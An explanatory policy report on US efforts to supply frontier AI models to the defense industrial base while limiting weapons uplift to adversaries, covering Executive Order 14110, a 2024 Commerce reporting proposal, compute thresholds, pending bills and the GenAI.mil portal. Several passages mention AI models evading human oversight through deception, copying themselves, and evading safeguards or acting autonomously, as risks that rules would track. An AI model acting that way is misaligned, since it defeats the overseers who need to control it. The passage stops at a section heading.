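# Frontier AI models in the US defense industrial base, and the aim of keeping weapons help from adversaries

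## What the defense industrial base is and what makes an AI model dual-use

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. One model can write software, summarize a contract, work through an engineering problem and answer questions about chemistry. Since 2023 the US government has wanted the American military and the companies that equip it to have the best of these models, and it has wanted to keep adversaries from using them to get help with weapons. Both aims appear in a reporting rule proposed in the Federal Register (2024) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls and industry surveys.

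The aims are hard to pursue together because much of what makes a model easy for a small defense supplier to obtain also makes it easy for anyone else to obtain.

### The defense industrial base

The defense industrial base consists of the companies and other organizations that design, make and maintain what the military uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) defines it broadly as all organizations and facilities that provide the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) with materials, products and services. These include companies that build aircraft carriers, sell intelligence analysis or supply laptops. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (2024) also lists university laboratories, not-for-profit research centers and government-owned plants. By the *Primer*'s definition, an AI company that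 sells a model to the Department is part of the base.

The Department estimates that the defense industrial base has over 200,000 suppliers, a figure that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, repeats in *Defense Industrial Base* (2025). Prime contractors, which deal with the Department directly, are at the top. Below them are major subcontractors, and then the makers of parts, electronic components and raw materials. In fiscal year 2023, the five largest domestic contractors (Lockheed Martin, RTX, General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman) received about $145 billion in total, according to the Congressional Research Service. The number of aerospace and defense prime contractors has fallen from 51 to 5 since the early 1990s.

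The Department knows little about the lower tiers. In 2020 it began tracing the suppliers of the F-35 fighter. GAO found that by April 2025 the Department knew the country of origin for the first two tiers of suppliers on 30,000 of the aircraft's roughly 40,000 parts. Officials estimated that this still covered less than 10 percent of all the suppliers that provide components and raw materials for those parts. One reason is that contracts do not require suppliers to provide this information. An official who wants to get frontier models to "the defense industrial base" therefore cannot list most of the firms in it or say which of them could use a model safely.

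The base also extends beyond the US border and beyond military work. Seven partner nations contribute to the F-35, and many suppliers sell to both military and commercial customers. Anyone writing a rule that gave "defense users" special access would have to decide how to treat a parts maker with one military contract and forty civilian ones.

### How a model differs from steel or chips

AI models are not unusual in having both civilian and military uses. Defense manufacturers have always bought inputs that civilians buy too. Steel goes into cars and tanks, and GAO notes that microelectronics go into cell phones and kitchen appliances as well as precision-guided munitions and hypersonic weapons.

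General-purpose AI models differ from other dual-use products, such as steel and chips, partly because they need much less adaptation between users. A manufacturer has to turn steel into armor plate, and an engineer has to design a chip into a guidance system, before either has a military use. The same AI model can help a marketing department, an aircraft maintenance crew and someone planning an attack, often with no difference except what each of them types.

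AI models are also easier to copy than physical goods. A trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, and copying them costs almost nothing. Training is expensive, and so are the computers that run the model for many users at once, but making a copy takes nothing away from whoever holds the original. By contrast, a steel plate can be in only one hull, and a shipment of chips has to cross a border in a box that a customs officer can, at least in principle, open.

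For physical inputs, the Department usually fears that someone will cut off its supply. China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which military electronics need, in 2024, and the Department estimates that 88 percent of microelectronics production and 98 percent of assembly, packaging and testing take place overseas. Shortage is a smaller problem for a model that an American company has trained, though computing capacity can run short. The larger problem is that another party can acquire a full copy of the model without removing the original.

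### The definition in Executive Order 14110

The legal term for models of this kind came from President Biden's order of October 30, 2023, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Section 3(k) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as an AI model that meets five conditions:

- Its developer trained it on broad data. A model trained only on radar signals, for example, would seem to fall outside.
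- It "generally uses self-supervision". In this kind of training the model learns by predicting parts of the data from other parts, such as the next word of a text, without people labeling each example. The word "generally" makes this more a description than a strict test.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
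- It shows, "or could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety.

The order gives three examples of such tasks. In the first, a model substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the second, it enables powerful offensive cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities against a wide range of targets. In the third, the model itself evades human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

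The fifth condition is the most important and also the vaguest. Counting a model's parameters is simple, but deciding whether it performs at a "high level" on a dangerous task, or whether a modification is "easy", takes testing and judgment. The definition sets no threshold for either. BIS planned to avoid this problem by applying its reporting rule to models that met technical conditions the Commerce Department would issue and update.

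The term "dual-use" is also slightly misleading here. It ordinarily means useful for both civilian and military purposes, but the order defines dual-use models by their dangerous abilities, whether or not they are useful to the military. A large model that was excellent at designing aircraft parts but had no dangerous abilities would not qualify. So when BIS argued in 2024 that defense manufacturers need dual-use foundation models, it was arguing that they need a class of models the order had defined by their risks. This is reasonable, since a model that is very capable in general will tend to be capable at dangerous tasks too, but that connection is not part of the definition.

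The examples don't include conventional weapons, so the drafters were evidently thinking mainly of other cases. A model that helped a foreign military design better missiles or drones could still qualify, because the examples follow the words "such as" and "a serious risk to security" is broad.

Under the last sentence of the definition, a model counts as dual-use even if its developer supplies it with safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its answers. This is presumably because safeguards don't remove the dangerous ability, and users may find ways around them. Without that sentence, a developer could have avoided the definition by adding a filter.

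President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Its successor, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, uses a different category, the "covered frontier model", defined by cyber capabilities alone. The 2023 definition therefore has no legal force, but it still matters because BIS based its 2024 proposal on it and because it covers biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, which the newer category leaves out.

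### Using a model and holding its weights

How reliable safeguards are depends largely on where the model's weights are. With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers or those of a cloud company it works with. Users send requests and receive answers over a network, but never have the model itself. Alternatively, users can get the weights and run the model on other computers, which need no connection to the developer. A model is called open-weight if anyone may download its weights. Someone who steals the weights is in much the same technical position as someone who downloads them.

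| What the developer may want to do | Hosted access | Someone else holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| See what users ask | Can log and review requests, unless it has agreed not to | Sees nothing by default |
| Block dangerous requests | Can filter both requests and answers | Holder can run the model without filters |
| Cut off a user | Can close the account | Has at most a legal claim |
| Fix or withdraw the model | Can do so for all users at once | Existing copies go on working |
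| Prevent retraining | Decides what retraining to offer | Holder can retrain, including to weaken refusals |

Hosted access gives the developer real control, but less than the table may suggest. The developer cannot tell from logged requests who is really behind an account, and a careful user can break a dangerous project into questions that each look harmless. Closing an account helps only until the same person opens another under a different name. Still, the developer can act on misuse it discovers, which it mostly cannot do once the weights have left its control.

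The order seems to account for this. According to the 2024 Federal Register notice, it called for companies to report, among other things, the ownership and possession of model weights and the physical and cybersecurity measures that protect them.

The same control can be a drawback for a military customer. A developer that can read hostile users' requests and cut off criminals can also cut off a contractor and, in principle, read the Department's requests. A defense user may therefore want the weights on its own closed network, where nobody outside can monitor or withdraw the service. An adversary would want them on its own network for the same reasons. Contracts can divide these powers, for instance by letting the developer install updates without seeing requests. But no purely technical setting gives independence to friendly users while withholding it from everyone else who might obtain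 a copy.

### Weapons uplift and two kinds of adversary

Weapons uplift is the added ability to develop or use a weapon that someone gains from a model, compared with what they could do without it. A model that accurately explains a passage from a chemistry textbook gives little uplift to a person who owns the textbook and can follow it, even if the explanation sounds alarming. It may give considerable uplift to a person who cannot follow the textbook. Because uplift cannot be judged from a model's answers alone, researchers try to measure it by comparing people who have a model with people who do not.

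The official texts of 2023 and 2024 express nearly the same idea without using the word. The executive order refers to lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts. In its proposal, BIS asks for the results of tests on lowering the barrier for non-state actors to develop, acquire and use biological weapons. "Lowering" a barrier implies a comparison with the barrier that existed before.

Uplift depends on which adversary is asking. BIS named "foreign adversaries or non-state actors" together as groups that might use dual-use foundation models to develop weapons, but the two groups' situations have little in common.

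A state with its own weapons programs already has specialists, laboratories, test ranges and factories, so basic explanations are of little use to it. A model could help it more by speeding up design work, producing more software, and doing analysis that would otherwise occupy scarce engineers. But the state could also train its own model, run an open-weight model on its own computers, or use its intelligence services to try to steal an American company's weights. Refusals and account checks on a hosted service are at most an inconvenience to an adversary with those options.

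A small group without expertise, by contrast, starts from very little, so competent advice could change what it is able to do, especially help in working out why an attempt failed. It also needs materials, equipment and practical skill that text can't supply, and lacking them may stop it even if it has a good model. Such a group is less likely to be able to steal weights or train a model, so safeguards on hosted models have a better chance of stopping it. Open-weight models weaken that protection because the group can use them without a company monitoring its use.

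The order's weapons example concerns "non-experts", so it fits the small group much better than the state, which has its own weapons scientists. A safeguard said to "keep weapons help from adversaries" could work well against amateurs and do almost nothing about a foreign defense ministry, or the reverse, as with some trade restrictions.

### The Defense Production Act

The government can use a general-purpose law from the Korean War, the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, to supply defense users. It lets the President direct, fund and survey industry for national defense. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) sets out the DPA's main powers. Under Title I, the government can issue priority orders, which require a company to accept a federal contract and put it ahead of other customers. Title III provides money to expand production through loans,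 loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies. Title VII includes the power to survey industry. Under that power, which the 2024 Federal Register notice quotes, the President may demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony, including for studies of how well American industry can support national defense. Presidents have delegated this work, and BIS now carries out these surveys.

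Title I suits some inputs better than others. According to the Congressional Research Service, the President must find before using it that a material is "scarce and critical" and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without significant disruption to the civilian market. An AI model is harder to call scarce than a metal alloy because its developer can copy it at will, although the computers that run it may well be scarce. The survey power needs no such finding, and BIS relied on it for the 2024 reporting rule. A bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026 would narrow Title I further, to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies.

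Most of the Act is also temporary and was due to expire on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding bill, moved the date to December 11. The bill became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists the few sections that have no expiry date. The survey power is not one of them, so it will lapse on December 11 unless Congress renews the Act again.

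## The 2024 Commerce proposal that treated frontier models as a defense input

BIS put this survey power to a new use on September 11, 2024, when it proposed that companies training the largest AI models report to it every quarter. Because the rule would have gone into the regulations for surveys of defense industries, BIS had to explain why those regulations should cover developers of general-purpose chatbots as well as makers of aircraft parts. In the Federal Register notice, it treated frontier models as an input that defense manufacturers need. The rule never took effect, but the notice shows what the government thought it needed to know and why.

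### BIS's argument

BIS began by claiming that AI models "are quickly becoming integral" to industries that national defense depends on. Makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers use AI to make their equipment more maneuverable, accurate and efficient. Makers of satellites, cameras and radar use it to capture signals and remove noise. Developers of cybersecurity software use it to detect and respond to attacks faster.

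According to BIS, dual-use foundation models (the 2023 order's term for broadly trained models with dangerous abilities) could improve these products further if built into them. The products might work in a wider range of environments, respond better to unexpected signals and stop more kinds of cyberattack. Other countries were already working on this for their own forces, so American manufacturers would have to do the same to remain competitive. Competitiveness also matters legally, because the DPA links the international competitiveness of American industry to its ability to support national defense.

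BIS concluded that the defense industrial base needed models that were available, reliable, and secure against attack, and it sought information on each need. The government had to know how many companies were developing such models or planning to, and what the models were like, to decide whether to stimulate development or support particular types of model. BIS warned that a product containing an unpredictable model could cause accidents, so it wanted to know how developers trained and tested their models. It also wanted to know how developers protected their models from hostile actors who might disable or manipulate them.

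BIS then wrote that the government must "prepare the defense industrial base" in case a hostile state or a non-state group used the models to develop weapons or other dangerous technologies. The government would use information from developers to determine whether the defense industrial base needed investment to "counteract the dangerous capabilities identified" or to ensure adequate safeguards against theft and misuse.

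This is a more modest aim than keeping weapons help from adversaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote of preparing, counteracting and safeguarding, and used "prevent" in this passage only to describe the purpose of the safeguards. Its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), described the goal as models with "limited risk of misuse". The rule would have given BIS no power to stop a training run or delay a release. BIS mostly treated weapons development with AI as something defense manufacturers should be ready for, much as they would be for an enemy's new missile.

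### Weak points in the argument

BIS supported its opening claim with footnotes to six company pages, most of which concern narrower kinds of AI than the models it wanted to survey. Shield AI's page is about software that flew a Kratos Firejet drone, RTX's is about an electro-optical sensing system, National Instruments' is about signals intelligence, and Northrop Grumman's is about protecting troops where GPS is unavailable. Software that learns to fly aircraft or sort radio signals would hardly be "applicable across a wide range of contexts", as the definition of a dual-use foundation model requires. The other two pages, one from IBM and one from Nvidia with Booz Allen Hamilton, are about cybersecurity and date from 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

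The examples therefore show that defense manufacturers use AI, but not that they use, or want to use, dual-use foundation models. BIS then claimed, without citing a source, that such models would make the same products better. This is plausible for cybersecurity software, since general models are good at finding flaws in code. It is less obvious for a radar or a missile launcher, where a small specialized model can run on the equipment's own computer and respond very quickly, while a frontier model usually runs in a data center.

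BIS could have made a stronger case by discussing how models can help with the work of making weapons, which its notice barely mentions. Manufacturers write software, check designs and prepare a lot of paperwork, and a general-purpose model can help with all of that without being part of the finished product.

BIS also proposed to question only developers and holders of large computing clusters, not defense manufacturers, even though the need it described was that manufacturers might be unable to get suitable models. The answers could show that a model existed and how its developer protected it, but not whether a small parts supplier could afford it or use it with sensitive military drawings.

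Some lawyers read the notice mainly as a sign of what the government wanted to buy. Inside Government Contracts, a legal blog, told contractors that BIS might use the survey to find capabilities the government was eager to buy and gaps the government might help companies fill. It added that the results could identify models secure enough for defense products.

### Who would have had to report, and what

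A company or person would have had to notify BIS after doing either of two things, or when planning to do so within six months:

- Conducting a training run that used more than 10^26 computational operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).
- Acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, and with links of more than 300 gigabits per second between its machines.

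An operation here is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or multiplication. The executive order set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA, and BIS left those models for a separate survey.

The duty applied to US citizens and permanent residents, to organizations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and to anyone located in the United States. A foreign company training a model abroad had no duty to report.

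Notifications were due by email on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, and each had to cover plans for the following six months. BIS would then send questions, which the company had to answer within 30 calendar days. It had 14 days to correct an incomplete submission and seven days to answer any later request for clarification. After its first report, a company with nothing new to report had to confirm that each quarter, and could stop after seven such quarters in a row.

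The questions would cover training activities, who owned and held the model weights, how the company protected both, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities by acting as an attacker would. BIS named four subjects on which it wanted red-team results:

- Lowering the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors.
- Discovering software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them.
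- Using software or tools to influence real or virtual events.
- The model copying or spreading itself.

Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons are missing from this list, although the press release mentions them. BIS could still have asked about them, because the proposed text allowed it to add topics. A more serious limitation is that BIS asked for the results of tests that a company "has conducted" but did not propose to require any particular test, so a company that tested less would have had less to report.

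BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It expected the survey to take new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. Even if the actual time were several times higher, the burden would be small for companies of this size.

### How the two thresholds fit together

To perform 10^26 operations, a cluster exactly at the reporting threshold and running at its theoretical maximum would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training is slower, partly because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40 percent utilization, the same run would take about 29 days.

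A company with such a cluster could therefore start and finish a reportable run between two quarterly notifications. This is presumably one reason BIS asked about plans six months ahead instead of relying only on reports of past activity.

Smaller clusters can do the same amount of training by running for longer. Over 90 days at 40 percent utilization, a cluster needs a theoretical maximum of about 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second to reach 10^26 operations. A company with a cluster about a third of the reportable size could therefore train a reportable model, and it would have to report the training run but not the cluster.

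### The January 2024 survey and the legal dispute

BIS had already collected this kind of information once. On January 26, 2024, it sent a mandatory survey, which it later called a pilot, to companies that it thought were building, or had plans to build, models that might meet the order's definition. BIS did not list the recipients in its notice, but Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) had named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as examples of companies the order would require to disclose information. The DPA bars the government from publishing survey answers unless the President finds that withholding them is contrary to the national defense. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging how useful the answers were.

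Critics argued that the survey power did not extend this far. Neil Chilson, then head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, told a House subcommittee that the DPA exists to spur defense production in emergencies, and that the order neither identified an emergency nor increased production (Chilson, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). He said the government normally uses industry surveys to decide where to spend money on expanding capacity. The order instead demanded confidential documents from companies that might have no government contract. The subcommittee's chairwoman, Nancy Mace, called this use of the Act "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal", and cited a letter from the attorneys general of 20 states (U.S. House of Representatives transcript).

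One of Chilson's complaints was that the order never mentioned a risk to the industrial base's ability to supply national defense. Six months later, BIS devoted most of the reasoning in its notice to that subject, which may be why it put defense manufacturers first and adversaries last. Inside Government Contracts also suggested that BIS might have emphasized national security because of the law it was relying on. If so, the claim that frontier models are a defense input was partly a legal argument, which would help explain why the evidence for it was thin.

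The new reasoning did not satisfy opponents. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), which campaigns against regulation, asked BIS to withdraw the rule. Ashley Mehra (2025) made the objection more carefully in *Executive Orders on AI*, a Mercatus Center policy brief. Mehra conceded that the survey provision is broad and that President Biden had "plausibly" drawn on it. But Mehra argued that, because the power exists to carry out the DPA, each demand needs a concrete connection to defense capabilities, a specific threat, and a tangible defense need. In Mehra's view, the order's concerns about ethics, bias and general social harm did not meet that standard, but courts would probably defer to an order requiring companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries.

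BIS could reply that the Act is broad. It leaves to the President's "discretion" which reports are "necessary or appropriate" to administer it, and it expressly covers industry studies. BIS also presented the rule as a continuation of its long history of industry surveys. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had also read the Act broadly, arguing that its application to AI "can be substantial". The legal publication Lawfare later noted that President Biden had used only the Act's information-gathering title, not its power to compel production.

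BIS seems to have had the better case on the text. The survey provision it quoted does not mention an emergency, and a company doesn't need a defense contract to be part of the industry BIS is studying. The objection about purpose is stronger. By BIS's description, most of its surveys cover matters such as employment, supply chains, finances and production, and some add "a few non-standard questions". In the AI survey, the non-standard questions would have been the main part. How a company protects its weights clearly affects whether the military can rely on its model. Whether the model can copy itself is less clearly relevant, especially if no defense manufacturer uses that model.

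### What became of the rule

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. This removed the instruction behind the proposal but not the underlying power, because BIS had also relied on the DPA itself and on Executive Order 13603, a 2012 order that delegates the President's powers under the Act. That delegation remained in force, and Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026) describes an order of March 13, 2026 that clarified parts of it. BIS could therefore probably survey AI developers again while the Act remains in force, though it would need another reason to do so.

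The Commerce Department's spring 2025 agenda also still listed the proposal under "Final Rule Stage", as reproduced in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). This is weak evidence that anyone planned to finish it, since the list contains dozens of other items. A tracking page for the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists it as a proposed rule and shows no final version.

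### Capable models below the threshold

Even if BIS had finished the rule, the 10^26 threshold would now miss many frontier models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier.

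Counting later stages of training would not change this. BIS defined training to include stages such as reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has clarified that its figure includes those stages too.

In 2024, BIS noted that its threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It expected more companies to cross the threshold as AI advanced, and wrote that updates to the thresholds might limit how many, which suggests it expected to raise them. Raising them would have made sense if better models always needed more computation, but developers have also learned to get better results from the same amount. To keep covering models of a given capability, BIS would have had to lower the threshold repeatedly, and each cut would also have brought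 in less capable models and more companies.

The effect on Anthropic might have been small. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter replying to backslashN, pointed out that the disclosure is consistent with the company's strongest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. A single run that large would have required a notification. BIS could then have asked about the company's other dual-use foundation models, because its questions were not limited to models above the threshold. Possessing a large cluster would have triggered the same process, although the proposal did not make clear whether a developer that rents a cluster "possesses" it.

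The threshold would fail more seriously if a company had no large cluster and kept every run below the threshold, because it could train a very capable model without ever having to contact BIS. Nesov guesses that methods introduced in 2026 let developers get the same result with about a third of the computation. If so, a model that used to take 3 × 10^26 operations would now take about 10^26, and further improvements would bring it below the threshold.

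During the comment period, Hodan Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the use of computing thresholds. Thresholds do have one advantage, because a company can estimate the size of a training run before starting it. A rule based only on test results could not give the government six months' notice, because nobody can test a model before it exists.

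In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare models by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A staff member at METR, which evaluates AI models, called this "directionally much better than just compute" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Loss reflects improvements in method that a count of operations leaves out.

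It still leaves out much of what happens in later training. Three successive Claude Sonnet models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored lower on the same index, 137 to 149. The testing setups varied, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Kaplan favors combining several measures, including tests of finished models and assessments by independent evaluators with access to developers' internal work. Pachocki and Kaplan were discussing how to pace AI development, but a reporting rule would face the same problem. BIS would probably have done best to use computation as an early warning and then require tests of the finished model, whatever its size.

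### Where such information comes from now

With the order rescinded and no final rule, BIS has no standing requirement for developers to report their training runs. The government can learn about some cyber capabilities through pre-release testing with a classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409. Developers also publish information voluntarily, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their loss figures, but they decide what to publish and when.

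The Department of Defense can also ask for information as a customer. A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would make this a duty for its largest AI suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes the bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, as 18 pages long. It would give the Secretary of Defense 180 days to issue the reporting rules. It differs from the BIS proposal in several ways:

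| | BIS proposal, September 2024 | Senate bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | US persons with a training run or cluster above the thresholds | Companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more with the Department of Defense, subject to other conditions |
| Who receives the reports | BIS | Department of Defense |
| Regular updates | Notification every quarter, then answers within 30 days | Certification at least every 90 days that the information is still accurate and complete |
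| Model weights | Who owns and holds them, and how the company protects them | Who has access to them, and what security measures apply |
| Dangerous abilities or behavior | Results of red-team tests | Past evasions of safeguards, unprompted autonomous actions and other concerning behavior |
| Incidents | No separate deadline | 72 hours for national security incidents such as stolen weights; seven days for material vulnerabilities or worrying conduct |

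A threshold based on contract value would cover an efficiently trained model that a threshold based on training operations could miss, as long as the Department spends enough on it. It also has a simpler legal basis, since a customer can set conditions on what it buys. In 2025, the Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies, so $100 million is a realistic figure for the largest suppliers.

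But a developer that sells little or nothing to the Department would not have to report under the bill, however dangerous its models. A dispute with the Department could also leave a company outside the rules. In May 2026, the Department agreed with eight companies to use their technology on its classified networks, but left out Anthropic after a dispute over restrictions on military use. Whether Anthropic would have to report would depend on its other contracts.

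The bill also targets spies and insiders more than weapons help. Banks told Vincent it would give the Pentagon "the visibility it needs to stop insider threats". The items Vincent lists do not include tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, which BIS specifically requested in 2024.

Other bills in Congress contain versions of this idea. Gillibrand had introduced a broader bill on military AI in June, the U.S. Senate's *To provide for secure and accountable use of artificial intelligence* (2026). It would also require defense contractors to report certain AI incidents within 72 hours or seven days, according to PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker. In the House, Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would apply to AI companies more generally. PYMNTS reports that they would have seven days to notify the Commerce Department after discovering certain dangerous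 incidents, such as a model trying to evade human oversight. Commerce would again collect reports from AI developers, but only after something had gone wrong.

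## How frontier models reach the military and its contractors

Most people can use a new model the day its developer releases it, but a military maintenance planner who wants help with a sensitive parts list usually has to wait. The Department of Defense first needs a contract with a supplier, security officials have to approve a separate version of the service, and someone has to find computers to run it. An engineer at the company that makes those parts faces similar restrictions but generally has to get access another way, because the Department built its main AI service for its own workforce.

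### The contracts of 2025

On July 14, 2025, the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with some independence. Albon (2025) pointed out in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Department did not specify the missions.

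OpenAI had received its agreement a month before the others. A CDAO official said at the time that the work would go beyond the Department's existing language models by prototyping agents that complete mundane tasks, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025).

The ceilings on the four agreements total $800 million, but they are a poor guide to spending. The Department of War announced a commitment of $1,999,998 to OpenAI at signing, or 1 percent of that agreement's ceiling. The contract database HigherGov reproduces a notice with the same figure for Anthropic. HigherGov's record of the OpenAI agreement, last modified on March 31, 2026, still shows about $2.0 million committed. By then an amendment had moved the possible end date from June 2026 to June 2027 and raised the potential value by one dollar. The Department may also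 have paid OpenAI through other contracts.

They are "other transaction agreements", which let the Department pay for prototypes without following many of its usual procurement rules. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected that the announcement treated commercial use as a reason to move faster, although it did not show that anyone had properly assessed the systems. Khlaaf accepted that some experimental contracts might not need such an assessment, but thought these did because the CDAO had said they would address critical national security challenges. The objection seems stronger for later steps than for these agreements, because a security authorization can give a million people access to a model and a $2 million prototype does not.

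Apart from the agreements, the CDAO was already giving military commands and headquarters staff access to commercial models through an Army service run by the company Ask Sage. Other staff could use models inside existing data platforms, including Advana and the Maven Smart System.

### Security authorization and hosting

Much of the Department's everyday work involves controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive but not secret and can include technical drawings and maintenance records. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) quotes a defense official as saying that such information "cannot be on a commercial model", so the Department needs an environment separate from the publicly available service.

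The Department sorts these environments by Impact Level, a scale for how sensitive the data handled by a cloud service can be. *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (DefenseScoop, 2026) explains the upper levels, and *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes the models approved for CUI.

| Environment | Information it may handle | Frontier models |
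|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial service | No CUI or classified information | New models, usually from the day of release |
| Impact Level 5 | CUI | Google's Gemini from December 2025; versions of ChatGPT and Grok from August 31, 2026 |
| Impact Level 6 | Classified information | Eight companies agreed in May 2026 to supply technology |
| Impact Level 7 | Top secret and other highly sensitive information | The same eight companies |

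A former defense official told Nextgov that moving a model from the top row to the second is "arduous". The Department has to find computing capacity, keep track of users and their differing security conditions, compile the data the model will use, and anticipate what people will ask. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the Department's networks, builds the environment, and the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways that attackers might get in or the model might get out.

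Classified work needs more separation. Emil Michael, the Department's chief technology officer, said in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) that secret and top secret work requires a cloud that only the Department can use and that is "air-gapped", meaning it has no connection to outside systems. A developer cannot push a new version of its model directly to such a network. Someone has to bring it in and approve it, so classified users are likely to wait longest for updates.

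The eight companies in the May agreements were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. They included model makers, chip suppliers and cloud providers, because a model on a closed network needs all three. DefenseScoop could not establish which of the eight already had full authorization. Anthropic was not one of the eight, but its model Claude had reached classified systems earlier through the software company Palantir.

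Computing capacity limits all of this. The Department asked for nearly $30 billion for fiscal year 2027 for "AI Arsenal", a program of supercomputers and supporting infrastructure. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, said in September 2026 that neither the Department nor industry had enough capacity. He called for matching model size to the task to reduce running costs (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). By that reasoning, someone filling in a travel form should often get a small, cheap model even if the Department has a contract for the best one.

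### GenAI.mil and its users

Department staff reach frontier models mainly through GenAI.mil, a web portal that opened on December 9, 2025 with a version of Gemini approved for controlled unclassified information (CUI). Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that Secretary Pete Hegseth emailed the workforce to say he expected every member to "log in, learn it", and use it immediately.

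On August 31, 2026, the Department of War added ChatGPT Mil from OpenAI and Grok for Government from Starshield AI to the portal. The Department says ChatGPT Mil supports "document-heavy unclassified work", including planning, policy, logistics and administration. Officials from OpenAI and the Department told Nextgov that they did not want people to use the portal's models for combat. The Department uses and tests other tools for combat.

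Use grew quickly. Michael said that the Department had 80,000 AI users in December 2025. GenAI.mil passed one million unique users about two months after opening, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. Fortune (2026) reported that the total had reached 1.7 million by the end of August, out of a workforce of about three million.

The number of regular users is much less clear. In June, Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day". In September, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil at least once and that about half a million seemed to use it "pretty much every day". Michael's figure was therefore almost certainly the number who had ever used it. Days later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly number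 higher than Mazol's all-time total. Either use jumped suddenly or the two figures measured different things. Mazol's half a million is the most useful of these figures because it separates habitual users from people who tried the portal once.

Even that figure doesn't measure how much the tools helped. Hegseth had ordered people to log in, so some of the growth probably came from people following that order. The Department also planned to decide future funding mainly by metrics of "usage and mission impact", and usage is far easier to count. An office that wanted to keep its AI budget would therefore have a reason to encourage logins whether or not they helped.

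### The 30-day target

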